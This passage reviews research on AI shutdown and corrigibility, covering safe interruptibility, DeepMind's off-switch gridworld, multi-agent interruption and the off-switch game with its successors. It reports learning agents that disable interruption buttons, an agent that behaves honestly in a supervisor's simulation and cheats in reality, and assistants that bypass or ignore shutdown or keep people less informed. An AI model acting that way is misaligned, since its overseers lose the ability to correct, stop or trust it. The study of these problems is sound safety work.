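Orseau and Armstrong also offer a counterexample to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. They used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had defined in 2011. It goes through a fixed list of possible worlds, acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a stretch. They couldn't use AIXI, the theoretical agent from Orseau's earlier work, because it doesn't explore enough to be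 sure of learning the best policy.

In its original form, this agent explores so rarely that θ could rise no faster than 1 − 1/log(log t), where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, it would obey 62% of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, so that θ can rise as 1 − 1/log t and it would obey 93% after a million steps. They proved that the modified agent meets the weaker, average version of their definition in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate.

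Nobody can build this agent, since it needs unlimited computing power. The proof still refutes the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption, but it doesn't show that the learners people build will accept interruption. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher total reward, could easily be made safely interruptible.

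### The "big red button" in the press

The paper's abstract describes an operator pressing "the big red button", and journalists took up the phrase. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the Lausanne group's follow-up, cites three of the resulting articles. Business Insider reported that Google had developed a big red button to stop AI from causing harm, Newsweek suggested that the button could save the world, and Wired wrote of a killswitch that could prevent an AI uprising. In Oxford's calmer announcement, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles quoted Orseau calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

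The Lausanne group rightly called the newspapers' description misleading. The paper is about training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a kill switch, not about installing one, which anyone can do.

### DeepMind's off-switch test

In 2017 eight DeepMind researchers, including Orseau and Tom Everitt, turned the idea into an experiment for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent has to cross a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The shorter route passes through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can also take a longer route and step on a button that disables the interruptions. An agent earns the highest reward by using the button, but a safely interruptible one should ignore it.

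The researchers trained two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruptions. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow needed two changes, however. The interruption kept the agent in its cell by replacing its chosen move, "left", with "up", so the researchers made Rainbow learn from the move it actually made. Otherwise it would have learned to associate the lost time with moving left, which would have given it a reason to use the button. They also stopped Rainbow from learning from several steps at once, as it normally does, because that makes it partly on-policy. A standard version of Rainbow with a stop button added might therefore not be safely interruptible.

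A second test in the same suite shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but after drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drinks the whisky because its update values actions as if it will always be able to follow the best policy later, which the whisky prevents. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it avoided the whisky.

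### Actions that somebody or something changes

Everitt returned to these results with Eric Langlois, who was affiliated with DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Langlois and Everitt's 2021 AAAI paper, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, covers both stop buttons and whisky with one model. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent carries out whatever action its policy picks, but in their modified-action Markov decision process, a further rule determines the action carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent an operator's override, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

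In "How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" (2021), Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt proved that Q-learning ignores every modification to the agent's actions and converges to the best policy for the unmodified world. This generalises Orseau and Armstrong's result, which covered only interruptions that switch the agent to a fixed substitute policy.

They also corrected the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning. There are two natural ways to run Sarsa when something changes the agent's actions. "Empirical Sarsa" updates on the next action the agent actually takes, while "Virtual Sarsa" updates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy, much as Safe-Sarsa does. Both are on-policy, but only Virtual Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning, so the difference comes from which next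 action the update uses.

Langlois and Everitt ran both versions, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, on simplified forms of the two DeepMind tests. The evolution strategy varies the whole policy at random and keeps whatever earns the most reward.

| Study | Algorithm | Disables the interruptions? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | A2C | Yes | Not tested |
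| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Rainbow | No | Yes |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Rainbow with a Sarsa update | Not reported | No |
| Langlois and Everitt | Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Langlois and Everitt | Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Langlois and Everitt | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Langlois and Everitt | Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm passed both tests. An algorithm that takes account of changes to its actions avoids the whisky but also disables the interruptions, and one that ignores such changes does neither. Langlois and Everitt see a solution only where the designer can choose how to present each change to the agent. Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the agent records the action it intended, because the effects of drinking then appear to be part of the environment. It ignores the change if the agent instead records the action it was forced to take.

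A third experiment concerned deception. The agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in simulation. It gets 2 points for honest work in reality and 0 in simulation. If it exploits a flaw in the reward function, it gets 3 points in reality and 1 in simulation. Before any real job, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

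Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job, tried to cheat both there and in the simulation, and were repeatedly caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there for 1 point. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, which earned the full 3 points. All 100 training runs gave the same policies. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earn the least, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

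These results weaken the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward. Many algorithms fail to do so when something changes the agent's actions, and designers can use this to make agents easier to control. However, the convergence proofs assume that the agent stores its values in a table, and the test worlds are tiny.

### The virtual world from Georgia Tech

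Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech and Brent Harrison, later of the University of Kentucky, tried a different method in *Enter the Matrix*. When someone presses the robot's interrupt button, its body stops and a person takes over the controls. Software then feeds the robot's learning program images and other sensor data from a simulation of its surroundings. The program continues its task there and keeps collecting reward, so it never learns to associate the button with losing reward.

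Bringing the robot back is harder, because its body may now be far from where it was working, and the agent would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the program. One copy steers the body back to work without learning, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. When the body reaches a place that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the copy in the simulation takes over again.

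They tested this with a Q-learning agent in a small grid. The agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed the button, which sent the agent in a random direction. The agent could disable the button by going to it.

| Condition | Total reward | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
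| The person presses it only after training | 5,655 | No |
| The person presses it during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world with the two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world without the two-stage return | 9,758 | No |

The 9,967 points in the virtual world include reward for work the agent did only in simulation, since its body spent 263 steps away from the task. In a variant with the button one cell higher and no penalty for being elsewhere, the agent disabled the button every time without the two-stage return.

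In the third row, a Q-learning agent learned to disable its button, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong. The agent probably recorded the actions it chose, but their theorem applies only if the agent records the actions it was forced to take.

Riedl and Harrison also misdescribe the earlier method as adding a parameter to Q-learning's update rule. Orseau and Armstrong leave that rule unchanged and apply the parameter, θ, to the choice of action. *Enter the Matrix* therefore offers an alternative to safe interruptibility and isn't strictly an extension of it.

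With Riedl and Harrison's method, the agent may learn to avoid the button if tasks are harder in the simulation than in reality, or to seek it if they are easier. The agent must also be unable to inspect or rewrite the code that switches its sensors to the simulation. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they say it is not guaranteed to work on an agent that can inspect or rewrite that code.

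### Many agents at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in the main NeurIPS proceedings in 2017, was the clearest extension by people outside the safety organisations. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Alexandre Maurer of EPFL, a Swiss university in Lausanne, wrote it with Hadrien Hendrikx of the École Polytechnique in France.

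"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" starts with an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore gain by following too closely, despite the small penalty. If it then starts to snow, Adam needs to slow down but can't do so safely.

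Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but it still learns from the interruptions of Adam's. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own wouldn't solve the problem, because each car also adapts to the other's behaviour.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over, either. It compares what the agent learns with the optimal policy, but with several learners the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they may never settle down. The Lausanne group therefore defined safe interruptibility by the learning process instead of its end point. A system has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for every choice of when to interrupt and with what substitute policy:

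1. There is a sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on θ.

Under these conditions, an agent learns the same thing from a given experience whether or not interruptions are possible. Interruptions can still make some experiences more common than others, and if the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, this may influence which one they settle into.

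### When the agents can see each other's actions

The group's positive result is that joint action learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough and use a "neutral" learning rule. These learners observe every agent's action and keep a value for each combination of actions. A rule is neutral if neither the update nor the experience it uses depends on θ once the state, the joint action and the current values are fixed. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include a next action that an interruption may have forced.

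A game that the paper uses for a different proof shows why. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same number. An interruption may change which pair of numbers the agents play, but (0, 0) always earns them 1 point each and (0, 1) always earns them 0. An agent that keeps a separate value for each pair therefore learns the same rewards whatever θ is.

That kind of learning soon requires a lot of computation. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, joint actions in every state. Many practical systems therefore use independent learners, which keep values only for their own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

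### Why independent learners fail, and how to repair them

The same game causes a problem for independent learners. Suppose interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. The second agent already prefers 1, so it plays 0 only when it explores. It explores with probability ε, picking 0 or 1 at random, and obeys interruptions with probability θ, so it plays 0 with probability (ε/2) × (1 − θ).

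With ε = 0.2 and no interruptions, the first agent finds that playing 0 is rewarded 10% of the time. With θ = 0.9, the rate drops to 1%. The agent can't see that interruptions caused the drop, so it treats the lower rate as a fact about the game. Its learning now depends on θ, which breaks the second condition.

The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether anyone was interrupted, and drop the interrupted steps from the training data. In the game, this leaves only the steps on which the second agent chose freely, so playing 0 is again rewarded 10% of the time. The group proved that, with this fix, independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration have dynamic safe interruptibility.

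Orseau and Armstrong had warned against this kind of deletion, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains why it works in the group's model. Deleting every step that ends at the edge of a cliff would make an agent conclude that its actions never lead there. In this model, however, whether to interrupt depends on the situation before the step and not on its outcome, so deleting interrupted steps doesn't hide particular outcomes from the agents.

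The method can still waste a lot of data. If operators always press both agents' buttons and θ is 0.9, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of steps are free of interruptions. That share shrinks as θ or the number of agents increases. In the car example, the method also requires Adam's car to send Bob's a signal about every interruption.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers thought

The conference published three reviews of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and all three treated interruption as a reasonable subject for machine-learning research. One reviewer wrote that the 2016 paper had "opened many avenues of research". Another called the setting very limited. The results covered only agents that store their values in tables, left out on-policy methods, and included no experiments. That reviewer also thought deleting every interrupted step looked too drastic.

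A reviewer pointed out that cars from different manufacturers might not share information. The published version says in response that safe interruptibility may be impossible for systems that don't communicate at all, and that cars would need common communication standards.

The same reviewer couldn't be fully confident in the proofs, and one printed formula appears to contain a slip. For a single agent, the group's first exploration schedule uses c/n where Orseau and Armstrong use c/√n. The chance of trying a suppressed action then shrinks as 1/n², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, so the agent may stop trying it. The paper also gives a slower schedule, based on log t, that doesn't have this problem, so the slip doesn't invalidate the main theorems.

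### Adding an adversary

Three of the four authors continued the work with Henrik Åslund, a master's student. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) added an attacker who tampers with what the agent perceives. They released it as a preprint marked as work in progress.

Åslund and colleagues begin with a gap in the earlier theory. Orseau and Armstrong's agent explores less and less until it always takes the action it rates highest. If operators can interrupt it in one state but not in another, and an attacker makes the second look like the first, the agent repeats what usually works and gets stuck where nobody can stop it. If it kept making a tenth of its moves at random, and had two actions to choose from, it would pick the way out with probability 0.05 per step and escape after about 20 steps on average. But it would also make some bad moves when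 nobody is attacking it. The paper presents this as a trade-off between acting optimally and being able to escape.

Permanent random exploration is dangerous because a robot that sometimes moves at random will eventually step off a cliff. To prevent this, Åslund and colleagues have the agent rank its actions and give the worst-ranked ones a probability of zero. This requires the designers to know roughly how many actions are dangerous. A more flexible version scales each action's probability with its estimated value, but it can only make dangerous actions very unlikely.

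They call an agent "virtuously safe" if it keeps some exploration, spreads that exploration over many actions so that an attacker can't predict them, almost never takes dangerous actions, has dynamic safe interruptibility, and converges to a stable solution. They prove that two designs qualify. This paper, too, extends Orseau and Armstrong's work, because one of its theorems includes their exploration result as a special case. The convergence proof assumes that the attacker hasn't yet corrupted what the agent sees, so it shows that the agent is well prepared for an attack but not that it will keep learning correctly during one. The preprint reports no experiments.

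### The authors' motives and main fields

Concern about advanced AI partly motivated the Lausanne group. Their NeurIPS paper says that progress in AI raises many concerns and refers readers to a list of AI principles from the Future of Life Institute, one of CHAI's sponsors. The sequel names uncontrollable general AI among the long-term risks and takes its list of problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. EPFL's press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), used a more everyday example, the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss city of Sion.

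The group had another motive from its own field, which was to make learning systems withstand "Byzantine" operators, who may behave arbitrarily badly. In the car example, Adam might brake on purpose to teach Bob's car dangerous habits. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on how computers can agree when some of them are faulty or malicious.

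The Lausanne group's established record was in distributed computing, not reinforcement learning. Guerraoui supervised research in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, and the sequel cites the group's papers on neural networks with failing parts and on training that survives malicious machines. Åslund's master's thesis, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), was a life-sciences project in the same laboratory. The European Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation supported the NeurIPS paper, which lists no safety funder. The group was therefore independent of the safety organisations.

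Riedl and Harrison had in mind robots that work around people, in healthcare, on errands or alongside soldiers. Reinforcement learning was more a tool for them than a speciality. Riedl is best known for research on computer-generated stories, and the two had written a 2016 workshop paper on using stories to teach human values to artificial agents.

Langlois and Everitt's work is closer to mainstream reinforcement learning. They introduce their model with ordinary engineering problems, such as preventing damage to robots during training and compressing a policy to fit cheaper hardware. Canada's research council NSERC supported the work. But Everitt had helped to write *AI Safety Gridworlds*, both authors were affiliated with DeepMind, and they thanked Orseau, among others, for feedback.

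## The off-switch game at Berkeley and its successors, 2016 to 2025

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility keep the agent's goal fixed and try to stop a shutdown from affecting its behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell instead gave their robot the goal of maximising a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot treats a press of the off switch as evidence about that utility, as MIRI's proposal with Russell had suggested.

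Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in an ordinary Markov decision process, uncertainty about the reward affects an agent's behavior only if the agent can learn more about the reward. Otherwise, the agent can average the reward functions it considers possible and act as if that average were correct. A person with an off switch gives the agent a way to learn.

### The value of waiting

In the off-switch game, the robot has one action in mind, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human, who knows this value. The robot doesn't, but it receives the same payoff as the human. It moves first and has three options:

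- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is written max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off using only the average value of U, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference:

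Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the bad action. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. It would still wait, but would gain only 0.1 by doing so.

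This works only if the human's choice depends on U. Lightning might also switch the robot off, but the chance of a strike doesn't depend on what the robot is planning. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. If the robot were 90% sure of its action, e would have to be below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

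A machine that doesn't let its user switch it off isn't always faulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" models human error with a "noisily rational" person, who lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and β is the amount of noise in the person's choice. The person errs most often when little is at stake. When β is close to 0, the person almost never errs, and when it is very large, the choice is nearly random. In the example, a β of 10 gives an error rate of 27% and makes waiting for the person's decision worth about 3.3. The robot stops waiting once β passes about 25.

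If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises with U. A correction is any case in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections don't come at random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random.

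Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Further uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### From preprint to main track

The paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented a version at an AAAI workshop in 2017, and IJCAI published it in its main track later that year. The same four people wrote every version. The June 2017 revision of the preprint lists all four at Berkeley, with Abbeel also at OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute.

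Researchers within reinforcement learning also wrote about shutdown. Russell and Andrew Ng published "Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning" at ICML in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng published a paper there in 2004 on learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. These two papers helped establish inverse reinforcement learning, which is the inference of a reward function from someone's behaviour. The off-switch game grew out of the same field and is modelled on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that the same four authors presented at NeurIPS in 2016. In CIRL, a robot and a human share a reward that only the human knows.

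The authors' standing is weaker evidence of whether their colleagues took up the subject. IJCAI listed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues under multi-agent systems and cooperative games, not under machine learning. The paper's acknowledgments thank CHAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute for supporting the work, alongside the US National Science Foundation and Berkeley's Deep Drive centre. Safety money therefore helped pay for the paper, which was unclear from CHAI's launch grant alone, and this is a second reason why the paper fails the motive test.

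### Obedience over many orders

The first reply was *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), also published at IJCAI. All four authors were at Berkeley, and three had co-written the off-switch paper. It dealt with a gap in the original game, which takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In the new version, the human gives the robot a series of orders, and the robot has to learn from them what the human wants.

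"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that learns the human's preferences can serve the human better than one that always obeys, but only by disobeying some orders. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

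That result assumes the robot has a correct model of what people can want. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models that left out features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some would have done better by always obeying. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did well in the end. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

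One of their examples suggests how such a model could lead a robot to ignore a shutdown order. The robot has three actions, which score −1, 0 and +1 on both features in its model. Whatever weights the human gives those features, the middle action is never strictly the best, so the robot will never obey an order to take it. If the middle action is shutting down, and the human orders it for a reason the model leaves out, the robot will keep running.

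To catch this kind of error, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally while checking how many it would have obeyed if each had been its only evidence. A robot with a sound model should have obeyed nearly all of them. If the robot would have disobeyed more than that, it keeps obeying every later order. The test works with a simple learner that picks whichever preferences make the orders most likely. This learner also behaves the same whether or not it has the right value for the human's error rate, β, unlike the theoretically optimal robot.

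*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can't become certain of someone's goal by watching an action that is also among the best for another goal, even if the person never errs. Someone walking to the kitchen, for instance, might want coffee or a sandwich.

### Any belief and any kind of error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had analyzed the case of a human who can err, but only for normally distributed beliefs and one pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed both restrictions. Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs, at Linköping University in Sweden, wrote it with Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University. They presented it at that year's AGI conference.

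They treat a person who errs with some probability as a rational player who, with that probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. This lets them use standard game theory, and they find that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chances of approving a good action and a bad one. The value of waiting is:

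P(good) × P(approve if good) × (average gain) − P(bad) × P(approve if bad) × (average loss)

The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one.

The two approval rates have to be separate because a single error rate can be misleading. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, so acting is worth 4 on average. A supervisor who approves everything is wrong only 10% of the time, but waiting for that supervisor is also worth 4, so the robot gains nothing by asking. A supervisor who stops every bad action and a fifth of the good ones is wrong 18% of the time, yet waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2.

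This is an extension in the strict sense. The group's independence from the safety organisations is less clear. The Australian Research Council partly funded the work, but Wängberg and colleagues say it grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, MIRI's programme of local research groups.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) objected that the idea of a person who tries to minimise their own utility is artificial, and that the robot in the 2017 model never learns anything about the human's preferences. Alessio Benavoli worked at Trinity College Dublin and his co-authors at IDSIA in Switzerland. The paper lists no affiliation with a safety organisation.

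In their model, the human gives the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter the human prefers. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these and then decides whether to try a new recipe, stick with the old one or ask. The researchers tested four ways of making this estimate in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, while a robot that kept only its single best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked.

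Benavoli and colleagues conclude from this that developers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. This is one of the few results in this literature that an engineer could apply directly, although it comes from a problem with one decision and two recipes.

### A mistake in the robot's own program

The original game allows the robot to be uncertain but not mistaken. Ryan Carey's AIES paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, instead considers a robot with a bug. MIRI supported the research, and Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, commented on a draft.

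Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, but the robot assigns equal probability to the two values. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it expects at least 2 from it whatever value of θ the human reports. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, the human's average result is below zero whatever orders they give.

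An off switch that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without a bug and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does, and the average is negative again.

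None of this contradicts the Berkeley theorem, which assumes that the robot's reward function and beliefs are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for the cases in which those assumptions fail. Milli and colleagues' test wouldn't catch every error either. A robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same would predict its orders perfectly and still do the bad one every time. Carey recommends building a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify on its own, and giving the robot a slight incentive to keep it. That returns to the problem MIRI started with, though Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the Berkeley framework.

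### What the human can't see

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that a robot may then do better to bypass its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. All six authors, including Russell, gave CHAI as their affiliation.

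In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
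|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and says no. A person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and says yes. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer that any question is about modern code, and so says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other arrangement does as well. They lose 1 point when the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, but gain 3 when it does so on version 1.0, where a person who couldn't see the code would have stopped it.

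Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always wait if the person knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. They also found that giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. Once the person can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

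### Why a short message can make things worse

The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, because the person can then make the decision alone. But Garber and colleagues proved that allowing the assistant a limited number of messages can make it defer less often than allowing it none.

The following example, which is not from their paper, shows how this can happen. There are three kinds of code and four kinds of computer, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The assistant knows which kind of code it is, and the person knows which kind of computer it is.

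| Computer | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | +4 | −3 | +4 |
| 3 | +4 | +4 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the assistant can't send any message, its best policy is to always ask. The person says yes on the first three computers, each of which gives a total of 5, and no on the fourth. The average is 15/12 = 1.25. Running code C without asking would lower the average, because the person could no longer stop the code on computer 4 and would still have to guess between A and B.

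Now suppose the assistant can send one of two signals with its question. If it asks every time, two kinds of code have to share a signal. It might use one signal for A and the other for "B or C", which gives an average of 18/12 = 1.5. It does better if it uses one signal for A and the other for B, and runs C without asking. The person then makes perfect decisions about A and B, worth 8 each, and C adds 3, for an average of 19/12, or about 1.58. The extra signal makes it worthwhile to bypass the person a third of the time. With a third signal, the assistant could identify the code exactly and would always ask again, for an average of 2.

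Garber and colleagues' own result is stronger. For any number of messages already available to the assistant, there is a game in which adding one more takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These arrangements require the person to draw conclusions from the fact that the assistant asked. Real people may not do this, so Garber and colleagues also studied a person who decides using only what they can see directly. Giving this person more information could still make the assistant defer less, and it could now also lower the payoff for both. The assistant might then have a reason to keep the person less informed.

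In all these games, the assistant bypasses the person only when that is better for both on average, so building it leaves nobody worse off. The danger is in assuming that they share a goal. If developers get the goal slightly wrong, the assistant will still tend to act alone, and they will have no reason to expect good results from that. The games also last a single round and assume that asking the person doesn't lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result depends on this assumption about asking. In the example with gains and losses of 10, the robot would stop asking if a question lowered the payoff by more than 4.

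Garber and colleagues published the paper in 2025 at AAAI, a leading AI conference, in its special track on AI alignment. Nayebi soon adapted their game for a new design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

### A philosopher's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a well-known result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that if learning something is free, a rational agent never expects to do worse by learning it before making a decision. Neth, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that the comparison fails in two ways.

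One problem is that some agents don't value information. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real system can only approximate it. An agent that knows it might update wrongly can have good reason to refuse information too.

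Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal agent. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to +90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Asking is therefore only slightly better. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books the room without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

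Rob still values information in this example. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide freely, listening would never do harm. But deferring commits Rob to doing what she says. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being equally likely to give a misleading answer whether the hotel is wonderful or merely acceptable. If she erred mostly in close cases, like the noisily rational person in the original paper, she could be wrong roughly 8% of the time before Rob stopped asking. Neth's general point still holds, because for any error rate above zero that doesn't depend on the stakes, Rob will stop asking once he is confident enough.

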